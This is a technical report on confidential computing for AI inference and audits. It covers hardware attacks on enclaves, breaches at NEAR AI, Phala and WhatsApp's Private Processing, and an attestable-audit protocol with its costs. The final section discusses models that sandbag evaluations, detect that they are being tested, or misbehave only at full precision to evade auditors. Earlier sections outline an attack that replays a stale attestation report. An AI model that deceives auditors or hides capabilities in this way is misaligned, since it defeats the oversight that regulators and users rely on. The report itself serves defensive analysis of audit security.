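| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost of parts | Vendor's response |
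|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall | control of the hypervisor | none | patches |
| Mior | control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and an attached device | not stated | patches |
| BadRAM | an altered memory module | $10 | patches |
| Battering RAM | a device on DDR4 memory | under €50 | out of scope |
| TEE.fail | a device on DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | out of scope |
| DDRop | a device on DDR5 memory | $159 | replay devices already out of scope |

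BadRAM fits the pattern because software can sometimes alter the memory module. The entry for DDRop reflects Intel's 2025 response to the company Fortanix, which had reported a possible attack using a device that replays memory. Intel said that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks.

The vendors had published these limits before the attacks. A large data centre has guards, cameras and biometric locks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that an attack like TEE.fail would be hard to hide there, because several people would have to obtain the equipment, bring it in and attach it to a running server.

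Critics reply that the people who can open the server work for the party the customer wanted to exclude. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government as realistic routes to physical access. Descriptions of the technology have encouraged customers to expect more protection. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave can keep the cloud provider from seeing what the enclave computes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential mode as including attackers with physical access to the host, although the processors that mode depends on do not protect against such attackers.

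In remarks quoted by the Ritual engineer, Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential virtual machines before moving to Apple, calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. Glaze sees the technology's purpose as making forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. DDRop's low price weakens that argument when the attacker can get into the building, but the argument still has some force when the attacker is a remote intruder or an administrator without physical access to the servers.

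The critics are right that customers need protection from physical attacks, though the vendors are also right that they never promised it. How much this exclusion matters depends on who owns the machine. A hospital using a large cloud operator can reasonably accept the remaining risk if it mainly fears hackers and individual employees. The exclusion is much more serious for an audit on the model company's own premises, because the company benefits from a good score and has unlimited physical access to the machine.

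### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and the software, but not where the chip is. Google, for example, publishes the firmware that starts its confidential virtual machines. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can run this firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compare two remedies in *Mind the Gap*. Both work at Flashbots, which developed one of them.

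With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), the cloud operator signs a statement that it owns the machine with a certain identifier. The chip includes this identifier in its attestation reports, and the hospital accepts a report only if the identifier matches one in a signed statement. If the operator sells the machine, the operator resets the identifier so that the old statement no longer matches the machine's reports.

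*Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes Flashbots' Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which also uses a TPM, a security module that records what software the host loaded at startup. The verifier gets one report from the enclave and another from the TPM, and checks that they refer to the same machine. It also limits the response time, to make it harder for an attacker to forward questions to a TPM elsewhere. Unlike POE, DCEA can detect an altered hypervisor, but it requires cloud operators to give customers access to the TPM. Flashbots has a prototype on Google Cloud. The tools for POE had not been released when the Ritual engineer wrote.

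*TEE Anchor* (2026) makes a third proposal, which is to have a trustworthy organisation endorse its own machines. It argues that this also deals with relayed TLS connections, since diverting a connection matters only if it ends at a machine that someone can physically attack. That conclusion depends on the organisation keeping every physical attacker away from its servers.

These schemes would stop someone from attacking a server at home and passing it off as part of a reputable cloud. Flashbots describes another use that would suit the hospital, for health institutes that have to keep patient data in a particular jurisdiction. But the schemes rely on the operator's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge that a colluding operator could remove an endorsed machine from the building, and it would still pass until the endorsement expired or someone revoked it.

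Proof of location therefore makes the cloud operator a named guarantor of physical security, but it does not protect the hospital from that operator. For an audit, the guarantor would have to be independent of the company, because a company vouching for its own building would add nothing.

### What one stolen signing key allows

Suppose an attacker uses TEE.fail to extract the attestation key from a server they own. If the hospital accepts any up-to-date Intel chip, the attacker can impersonate the approved service without going near the machine that normally runs it. The attacker still has to divert the hospital's connection, but the forged report can contain the expected measurement, a fresh random number and a public key that the attacker controls, and the hospital would encrypt its records to that key. The company could lose its weights in the same way, by releasing their decryption key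 in response to a forged report about a program that isn't running.

The signing key can't decrypt records that the hospital sent earlier to a genuine enclave, because it only signs reports. Intel can also revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft. Until then, requiring proof of location would block keys taken from unlisted machines, but not a key that an insider extracted from a listed one.

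A thief can forge audit results without diverting anyone. A company with a stolen key could sign a score for a test it never ran, together with the hash of any model it chose. Regulators would then have reason to doubt genuine results signed with the same key. A transparency log would help only with results published before the theft.

Running the audit with several operators helps with false scores but makes secrecy worse, a trade-off that the Ritual engineer describes for enclaves in general. Suppose each of three operators has an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, and the regulator accepts a score only if all three agree. A false score then requires all three to be compromised:

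0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

But each operator's enclave also holds the company's weights and the auditor's questions, so one compromised operator is enough to expose them:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or about 1 in 7

With one operator, both risks would be 1 in 20. The calculation also assumes that the operators fail independently. If all three used Intel TDX and the regulator accepted any up-to-date machine, one stolen key could sign all three scores.

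## Confidential inference services in use and how they have failed

In 2026, intruders broke into the confidential inference services of NEAR AI and Phala, companies that sell inference inside enclaves, through software flaws and careless settings. They did not attach anything to a memory bus, and the hardware worked as designed. Apple and Meta had by then built enclaves into products for the general public, and an audit of Meta's system found similar weaknesses before launch.

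### How a phone checks a server

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the user's device. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build of the server software in a transparency log, and a user's device communicates only with servers whose attested measurements match the log. Apple also released a virtual research environment where outsiders can test these claims.

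The device does this check automatically, which matters because few people would compare hashes themselves. The log also makes it hard to target one person. To read a particular user's requests, Apple would need that user's device to accept an altered build, and the device would accept it only if Apple had listed it in the public log.

A log can't prevent a bad build, though, so somebody has to examine what Apple publishes. Apple also wrote the software that does the checking on the device. Outsiders can examine less of some other services. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for open confidential serving, describes the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute as difficult to verify.

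WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but a model on Meta's servers has to read a chat to summarise it. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which runs the model inside enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. sysdesign-wiki, an online catalogue of system designs, lists three parts around the enclave: a relay that forwards requests without revealing to Meta who sent them, a public ledger of approved software, and a service that verifies attestations. Parties independent of Meta have to run all three for the design to work fully. If Meta ran the relay, for example, it could pick out one journalist's requests and direct them to a server it had tampered with.

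### Protecting data and protecting weights

Apple and Meta designed these services to hide users' data from the operator. The company in the hospital example also wants to hide its weights from the cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out principles for protecting both data and weights, but it describes a design, not a running service. It treats the two protections as independent aims, so a service can provide either or both, because data and weights reach the enclave by different routes and need separate designs.

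The design requires that the model's owner be able to confirm which program receives the weights and trace where that program sends them. The same check is optional for the user's data. Without it, the data can still be safe from the cloud operator, but the user has to trust the model's owner. The hospital would need the optional check, since it wants to hide its records from the company too.

For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to a RAND report that defines five security levels for weights. The top two are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable nation states. These levels require an enclave that resists physical attacks, an encryption key that never leaves the enclave, and code audited and signed in advance. AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their processors' security guarantees, so a company using these chips would have to protect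 against such attacks in some other way, such as by guarding the building.

The design also allows for an accelerator that holds the only decryption key. Software on the main processor would then just pass ciphertext along, so it would not need an enclave. NVIDIA's confidential mode still needs an enclave on the main processor.

An operator who cannot log in to a virtual machine can usually still use its control plane, the administrative interfaces for shutting machines down, copying them or changing their settings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest restricting access to these interfaces as well. An attack at Phala a year later showed why this restriction is needed.

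### OpenAI and Cohere

*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported in September that the Canadian company Cohere had started offering businesses confidential inference at no extra charge. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment on a confidential virtual machine with GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation report, and it has registered the approved measurements with Intel's verification service. Kerner found it unclear whether a full check happens for every request or only when the machine starts.

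OpenAI was further from a product. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect misuse that becomes visible only over several interactions. It is compatible with zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing them. That promise does not by itself prevent a provider from reading a prompt during processing. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

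In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found in September that none of the major model APIs offered or documented inference with enclave attestation. Ansari rated such inference "near-term", meaning the technology existed but needed roughly two to three more years of integration.

### What auditors found at WhatsApp

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in April 2026, describes 28 problems in Private Processing, eight of them high-severity. Several involved data that the enclave loaded but the measurement did not cover.

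One example was a configuration file of environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a file of code to load before anything else. The enclave read the configuration file after the hardware had taken the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used LD_PRELOAD to load code that copied every message to another server. The attestation report would still have shown the approved measurement. Meta now restricts the characters that environment variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

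The measurement also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have listed a fake device in them and given it access to protected memory. Meta wrote a new bootloader that checks the tables, and any tampering now changes the measurement.

WhatsApp required recent AMD firmware, but its check was also flawed. It took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware itself helps to produce, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version. The app now compares the number with AMD's signed certificate.

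The attestation reports could also be old. They contained no timestamp and no random number from the user's phone, which made the following attack possible:

1. An attacker breaks into one genuine enclave once, perhaps through a side channel, and copies its attestation report and the keys for its encrypted connections.
2. The attacker sets up a server anywhere in the world and presents the copied report.
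3. The phone finds a genuine signature and an approved measurement. Nothing in the report shows its age.
4. The phone sends its messages to the attacker's server.

An attacker would therefore have needed only one brief break-in to continue the attack indefinitely. Meta now includes a random number from the phone in each report, but this does not prevent the relaying that Sardar and colleagues described. Trail of Bits recommends tying the report to a value computed from the whole exchange that sets up the connection.

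Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch. It left eight unfixed, all minor, and explained why in each case. Trail of Bits regards the failures as flaws in implementation rather than in the idea of an enclave, but expects other services to have the same flaws. It also notes that outsiders still struggle to reproduce the software images.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

On 9 November, NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an intruder had run code on one of its inference servers. The intruder could have observed requests that the server was processing on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI also confirmed that account details for about 100 users were stolen, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that ran on an older system outside the enclave.

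The company attributed the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source serving program it ran inside the enclave. Miller, who has audited such services as a volunteer, gives a fuller account in which NEAR AI's own choices mattered as much:

- SGLang has an administrative address for updating a model's weights. It can turn data sent to that address into running code, so operators are supposed to protect it with a password.
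- NEAR AI's configuration never set a password. Anything that could reach the address could use it.
- NEAR AI's proxy, the program that stands between SGLang and the internet, was supposed to block outside requests to such addresses. A flaw in the proxy let one through.

Miller dates the intrusion to between 6 and 8 November, so the exposure may have lasted longer than the single day the company reported.

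If the hospital had been a customer, it could have checked the signature, confirmed that the processor and the GPU were in confidential mode, and matched the measurement to NEAR AI's public code. Every check could have passed, because the vulnerability was in the approved software itself. The hospital would then have encrypted its records to the right enclave, and the intruder could have read them inside it once they were decrypted.

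The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reported on 10 November that NEAR AI had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. The browser maker Brave runs some of its assistant's chats in NEAR AI's enclaves, so users of that assistant may never have dealt with NEAR AI directly. NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any of those chats.

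### Two break-ins at Phala

Phala offers only enclave-based inference. Researchers at the security company Dragos exposed its November breach by planting bait. Between July and November they sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link and fake passwords or keys. Some were keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it revealed which prompt they had read.

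The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the bait exposed months of data theft at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. At one provider, the thief took every baited request sent during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, so the thief was copying traffic as it arrived.

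An enclave should protect against this kind of theft, because an attacker who copies incoming traffic gets only ciphertext. Miller argues that Phala's enclave would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. But the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, and the attacker had also broken into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that production traffic at Phala was passing through software left in such a mode.

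Developers have good reasons to want a way to bypass an enclave's protections, because hiding data from the operator also makes faults hard to diagnose. But if the bypass is left available on a live server, the service can lose its protection without users noticing, unless the measurement records the bypass mode and the customer's software refuses it.

An earlier attack at Phala came through the control plane. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that customers can add a script that a confidential virtual machine runs just before their own programs start. The script has full administrator rights and can read the customer's decrypted secrets. Some of Phala's interfaces let a user change this script without checking that the user owned the machine.

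On 31 May and 1 June 2026, an attacker used the flaw to install a script on about 100 machines. The script copied each machine's secrets to an outside server. Saving the change restarted the machine, so the script ran immediately. The hardware and the attestation system were intact. A check a customer made when first setting up a machine would not have covered the new script.

The attack lasted about a day, and a customer noticed it before Phala did. Phala fixed the flaw within an hour of the report because its code already contained a safe way to look up a machine. The vulnerable interface had been written with an AI coding assistant, which used a lookup without an ownership check. Ordinary tests missed the flaw because they normally check only that an owner can change a machine. Phala now also tests that a stranger can't.

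### Attested code, unattested behaviour

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, treats attestation as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy evidence, because it identifies the code and configuration that ran but does not establish that they behaved correctly. NEAR AI's server had an unintended flaw, but attested code can also surprise users when it does exactly what its developers intended.

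Venice, a company that resells inference from NEAR AI and Phala, offers what it calls end-to-end encryption. The user's app encrypts a prompt for the enclave and supplies a key with which the enclave should encrypt the answer. Miller explains that this key is sent outside the encryption, in a part of the message that Venice's server rewrites on every request. An insider at Venice could therefore substitute a different key, and the enclave would encrypt the answer for someone other than the user. KTibow, the researcher who reported the problem, adds that an operator could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, which would expose the prompts as well as the answer.

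To find this, a hospital would have had to read the code and check where the key came from. Comparing the measurement with the published code would not have revealed it, because the two would have matched.

Kang and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically in a review called "Attested Code, Unattested Behavior". They audited six enclave-based systems for AI inference and identified nine recurring classes of failure. In three of the examples that Kang gives, verification could succeed even though something important was wrong or missing:

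- The model was not the one the user had approved. A hospital could receive answers from a smaller model than the one its regulator had examined.
- Nobody had checked the generation settings. Settings such as the amount of randomness or the maximum length can change a model's answers even when the weights are right.
- Nothing showed that the attested processor and the attested GPU had worked on the same request.

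The failures in these examples concern integrity, while the break-ins concerned privacy. Kang points out that a program can preserve integrity but violate privacy by returning the right answer while also writing the prompt to a log that the operator can read. The nine classes show how varied the gaps are, but not how often attackers exploit them.

### Reading the code and proving things about it

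Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for these problems. NEAR AI publishes the code and configuration of its confidential service, so the missing password was publicly visible. Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can check whether it logs or exports data. Attackers can read published code too, so publication helps most when a reviewer finds a flaw first and the operator acts on it.

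Reviewers nearly found the flaws in NEAR AI's service. The company teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had published a review of every software image NEAR AI had released since July, several dozen in all. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control addresses required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected those addresses from the internet. They missed the address that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. But their warnings were specific enough to act on, and the addresses still required no password in November, so the failure was partly one of not responding to known problems.

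At Venice, four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had examined the code with the replaceable key and missed the problem. Professional reviews are rare. Miller knows of only one for the software these three companies use, a 2025 audit of dstack, the open-source system that NEAR AI and Phala build on. Miller also knows of no enclave-based provider that offers a reward for finding flaws.

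An audit before launch, such as the one at WhatsApp, covers only the version the auditors saw, and operators change their software often. If a service releases dozens of images in a few months, somebody needs to review each one, or at least the changes.

A formal proof covers every possible run of a program, not just the cases a reviewer thinks of. Kang's group has built two demonstrations. One of them, Verity, serves Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It comes with a proof that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. The proof rules out a leak between users. A server saves time by keeping intermediate results in memory, and if it reused memory from one patient's request without clearing it, part of that patient's record could influence the next user's answer. No ordinary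 memory check would detect this, because the program would be reading memory it was allowed to read.

Bastion, the other demonstration, applies to an existing program, llama2.c. Bastion's developers proved that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights of the right shape for Llama-2-7B, so a company could keep its weights secret while the hospital relied on the proof.

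Both differ greatly from a commercial service. Llama2.c is a small program that runs one family of models, whereas SGLang is a large, frequently changing system that supports many models and GPUs. A proof about the model server also doesn't cover the programs around it. The attacker at NEAR AI first got past the proxy, and the attacker at Phala used a dashboard and a setting. Bastion's proof shows where the output goes first, but the program that reads it from the private channel can still mishandle it.

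### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

After Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many inference providers, removed three providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that OpenRouter had not named them by 1 December, but according to Miller, one was apparently Phala, an enclave-based provider. Enclave-based providers handle at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. If Phala was one of the three, this could suggest that enclave-based providers fail about 100 times as often as the others for the same amount of traffic.

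That calculation would be badly misleading. Attackers break into companies, so the number of providers of each type matters more than how many tokens they process, and a single case isn't enough to estimate a ratio.

The number of failures is also unknown. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that not all affected providers have posted publicly. The three breached providers in Dragos's study did not know about the thefts, so they could not have disclosed them. Dragos could detect only thieves who used what they stole, so the study would have missed anyone who copied the prompts and only read them. NEAR AI knows that an intruder could have seen confidential requests, but has not said that the intruder did.

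Disclosure probably also differs between the two kinds of service. Enclave-based providers tend to publish their code, and volunteers look for flaws in it, so more reported flaws may reflect more scrutiny rather than worse security.

Providers that offered only a promise, without an enclave, also had failures in the same period. Kang cites Notion's disclosure that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract not to. The AI company MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and later opened them, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. Nobody has a complete count of failures at either kind of provider, so the incidents at NEAR AI and Phala do not show that enclaves protect data less well than promises do.

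Even with complete reporting, the breach rate would be very uncertain. If five comparable enclave services ran for a year and one had a breach, the observed rate would be 20 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 72 per cent. This calculation also assumes that breaches at the five services are independent. NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encryption all depend on dstack, so a single flaw in dstack could expose the users of all three at once.

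## Attestable audits: protocol, threat model and prototype

A confidential inference service mainly has to keep its users' prompts from the operator. An audit of a secret model has to protect both the company's weights and the auditor's questions, and the two parties don't trust each other. In the past, either the company handed over its weights or the auditor sent its questions to the company's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that external evaluation needs to protect both sides, and that existing methods neglected the evaluators in particular.

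Schnabl and colleagues avoid this choice by running the test in an enclave, where neither side can read the other's secret. Their protocol also covers what happens to the model before and after the test, because a signed score helps the hospital only if it applies to the model that processes the hospital's records.

### Preparing, testing and serving the model

The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test, which consists of a program and a set of questions, both hidden from the company. Each of the three stages then starts a new enclave from a public software image. The enclave publishes an attestation report containing a new public key. Anyone sending a secret to the enclave checks the report, then encrypts the secret with that key.

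Some enclaves are too small for the full model, so the protocol includes an optional preparation stage. The company sends the full model, and the enclave quantises it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions, and the hardware signs the two hashes together. The company gets the smaller model back encrypted. The signed hashes go into the transparency log as evidence that the smaller model came from the full one.

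The audit itself takes five steps:

1. The company sends the quantised model to a fresh enclave.
2. The auditor sends the test program and the questions to the same enclave.
3. The enclave runs the program on the model in a sandbox, so that neither can tamper with the code that computes the hashes. The program produces a single overall result, such as a score.
4. The enclave hashes the model, and hashes the program and questions together. The hardware signs a report containing the hashes.
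5. The enclave publishes the result and the report, then shuts down.

When the model goes into service, another enclave downloads the signed records and includes them in its opening report. The company sends the full or quantised model it wants to serve. The enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the records. The hospital checks the report and sends an encrypted patient record. It receives the answer and a signed statement containing the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer turns out to be dangerous, the hospital can show the regulator what an approved model did. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same kind of statement in court to prove that an audited model was driving.

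### Goals and adversaries

The protocol has six security goals.

| Goal | What it requires | How the protocol tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the model's weights and code | a signed hash of the model |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | a signed hash of the program and questions |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the questions stay secret | encryption to keys that exist only inside the enclave |
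| Transparency | Anyone can rebuild and inspect the enclave's software | a public image, build scripts and the log |
| Statelessness | No trace of one user's prompt reaches another user | a fresh enclave with cleared memory for each session |
| Output verifiability | A user can confirm that an answer came from the audited model | a signed statement with each answer |

An attestable audit has to meet its requirements against two kinds of adversary. A network adversary can intercept, alter or forge messages. A physical and privileged adversary can copy the machine's memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state and exploit side channels. Schnabl and colleagues exclude attacks that only block communication, so an operator could still stop an unwelcome result from reaching the log.

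Statelessness could make the service slow, because the enclave in the published protocol shuts down after one answer, and copying a model into the prototype's enclave took up to two minutes. A hospital would have to wait for the next enclave to load unless the service kept loaded enclaves ready.

The printed protocol also omits the protection against replayed messages that the paper says a real system would need. Without it, someone who broke into one enclave could keep using its old report and keys. Trail of Bits found that an attacker could have done this with WhatsApp's system.

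### The result that the hardware doesn't sign

According to the paper's text, the signed report binds the model and the test to the result. In the printed algorithm, however, the hardware signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the result, which the enclave publishes next to them.

Suppose the enclave finds 12 toxic answers in 500. Its messages pass through the host machine on their way to the log, and the operator changes the 12 to a 2. The report's signature still verifies because it does not cover the number. When the model goes into service, the next enclave downloads the false result and has the hardware sign it along with every answer, so the hospital receives a false score with a genuine signature.

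This is almost certainly a mistake in the listing, since the paper's notation specifies a hash of the output. Two other lines also contain mistakes. One encrypts the quantised model with a value that the company has already sent over the network, instead of the secret key that the text specifies. The other tries to recover the auditor's key from the company's message. The prototype's code may be correct on all three points, and adding the result to the signed data would take one more entry. But a developer who followed the listings exactly would build a system that fails at its main task.

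### The prototype's scores

Schnabl and colleagues built the prototype for AWS Nitro Enclaves and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly published model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. For XSum, the model writes short summaries, which the program compares with reference summaries. ToxicChat contains messages from real conversations, some of them attempts to provoke a toxic reply, and a small classifier labels the model's replies as toxic or non-toxic.

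The researchers repeated the tests on the same number of cores without an enclave, on twice as many cores, and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Machine price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
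| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The three CPU versions ran the same quantised model, and the paper attributes their different scores to randomness in how the model picks words. Nothing suggests that the enclave changed the model's answers.

The difference in accuracy between the enclave and the GPU may be smaller than it looks. Excluding answers that the program could not parse raises the enclave's score from 51.4 to 57.4 per cent. Attestable Audits gives two scores for the GPU, 54.6 and 58.9 per cent, and doesn't clearly explain why they differ. If the higher one also excludes unparsable answers, the real gap is 1.5 points rather than 7.5.

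A signed score therefore has to come with a statement of what it counts. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* makes this point with the phrase "Integrity is not coverage". It gives an attested benchmark run its highest grade for evidence because nobody could have altered or invented the record, but it also says important records should state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. The prototype skipped prompts that were too long for the model's context window. If the test were secret, the public could not know how many were skipped unless the result included the number.

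Under the same proposal, an audit's grade depends on its weakest point, so strong evidence cannot make up for a weak auditor. Attestation would therefore do little to raise the grade of an audit designed by a company's own staff.

### What the enclave cost

The paper's introduction gives the cost of the audits as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The prices in the table give a different answer for the GPU:

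- enclave compared with the same number of unprotected cores: $5.80 ÷ $2.61 = 2.2
- unprotected cores compared with the GPU: $2.61 ÷ $0.12 = 21.8
- enclave compared with the GPU: $5.80 ÷ $0.12 = 48

The 21.7-fold figure is therefore for an ordinary CPU. The paper's section on trade-offs uses it correctly, but the introduction and conclusion apply it to the enclave, which cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

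Running the model in an enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it without one, mostly because of the way Amazon rents out Nitro enclaves. An enclave takes its cores from a larger machine, so the researchers had to rent eight cores, at twice the price, to give the enclave four. The enclave's protection added little to the cost, slowing the four cores by about 10 per cent, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second.

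The factor of 48 between the enclave and GPU versions mixes the effects of the enclave, the processor, the software and the rental price. The GPU version had no enclave, used 16-bit weights and ran vLLM instead of llama.cpp. Its weights take up 16 GB, and an L40S can read about 864 GB per second from its memory, so it can generate at most 54 tokens per second for a single request. To reach 202 tokens per second, it must have handled several requests at once, unless that figure also counts prompt tokens. A 4-bit model on the GPU would probably have widened the gap.

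Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential mode to have an overhead of perhaps five times. Later benchmarks suggest that this estimate is too high. The largest throughput loss measured on such GPUs was 57 per cent, equivalent to a 2.3-fold slowdown.

A small audit is cheap even at CPU prices. The summaries had a median length of 38 tokens, so 500 of them come to about 19,000 tokens. Writing them would take the enclave nearly three hours and cost $1.10, not counting the time to read the documents. But an AI agent evaluation that used 100 million tokens would cost $5,800 and take one of these machines more than a year and a half.

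### Trusting Amazon

Schnabl and colleagues argue that isolation and memory encryption keep out an adversary with physical and privileged access. On Nitro, these defences can't keep out Amazon, which runs the cloud, makes the enclave system and signs the attestations. Imamura (2026), whose later proposal is also named *Attestable Audit*, adds that Nitro enclaves rely on the hypervisor for isolation. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP are designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor, but an auditor using Nitro has to trust the hypervisor.

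The prototype therefore protects the company and the auditor from each other and from outsiders, but not from Amazon. That may be enough when Amazon has no interest in the outcome, but it would not be if Amazon's own model were being audited. Moving to Intel or AMD hardware would make the chip vendor and the operator different companies, though physical attacks on those chips would still contradict the paper's threat model.

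"Attestable Audits" acknowledges that everyone has to trust the hardware vendor. It uses Nitro as a lowest common denominator, but according to the paper the protocol would also work on TDX and SEV-SNP. The paper proposes running the audit on several kinds of enclave so that each party can choose whose attestation to believe, and acknowledges that this would make the score more reliable but weaken secrecy.

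### Testing a smaller model

If the company has its quantised model tested but serves the full one, the hospital relies on a different model's score. The signed hashes prove that the quantised model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

The results in the paper's appendix are somewhat reassuring. Outside the enclave, the 4-bit version of Llama answered 56.2 per cent of questions correctly, counting only valid responses, and the 8-bit version 57.5 per cent. Most of the 2-bit version's loss of accuracy came from invalid responses. The 2-, 4- and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500, but differences that small are almost no evidence that one version is safer than another.

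These results also come from an ordinary model, not one built to pass an audit. Because rounding changes every weight slightly, a company that knew which version the auditor would test might be able to train a model that misbehaves only at full precision, and the averages reported here are no evidence against that.

The simplest solution is to serve the quantised model, which the protocol allows. The hospital then uses exactly the model the auditor tested, but loses some accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues note that an enclave with a GPU could run Llama-3.1-8B without quantising it. They expected that models too large for one GPU would still need the preparation stage, but confidential computing now works across several GPUs. They suggest that the same stage could cover fine-tuning. The models before and after fine-tuning would then be worse substitutes for each other, because fine-tuning is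 meant to change how a model behaves.

Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that a poor hashing scheme can give two different models the same hash even if the hash function is sound. This could happen if the scheme didn't fix the order of the weights, or computed the hash too early while the model was loading. Hashing a single complete file avoids the first problem. To avoid the second, the enclave must run exactly the bytes it hashed.

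### What leaves the enclave

The enclave hides the weights, but its outputs still depend on them, so users can try to steal the model by querying it. Schnabl and colleagues call this a residual gap and offer no remedy.

The audit result can also leak the model's weights. The auditor's program is secret, and the company has to let it run with the model without knowing what it does, so a dishonest auditor could make it hide pieces of the weights in its output. The protocol limits the program to one aggregated result but sets no maximum size. A count of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries less than nine bits, which is harmless for a model of several gigabytes. A written report, or a score with thousands of decimal places, could carry far more. The company should therefore insist that the public part of the enclave's software enforce a narrow output format.

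The auditor's questions are at similar risk if the model comes with secret code as well as secret weights. The algorithm printed in the paper puts that code in the same sandbox as the test program, where it might be able to read the questions or interfere with the scoring. The paper suggests putting the model's code in the public image, leaving the weights as the company's only secret. Companies that consider their inference code a trade secret may object, but without this step the auditor has little reason to trust the score.

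The company can also learn something about the questions from the scores if it can repeat the test with slightly different versions of its model. The protocol lets the auditor control these repeats because every audit uses a new enclave with new keys. The company cannot reuse the auditor's old encrypted message, so the auditor must send the questions again for each audit.

### Passing the test and behaving differently

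Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform during evaluations as one reason for better audits, but their protocol does nothing to detect such models. The hash shows that the hospital uses the same weights the auditor tested, but those weights can respond differently to a test than to a patient's record. A model that hid a dangerous ability during the audit would receive a genuine signature on a misleadingly low score.

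Keeping the questions secret stops a company from training its model on the answers, but the model could still detect that it is being tested. The prototype's multiple-choice prompts told the model in capital letters to reply with only A, B, C or D, an instruction few doctors would give. An auditor could make the questions more like ordinary use, but would still be judging the model only by its answers.

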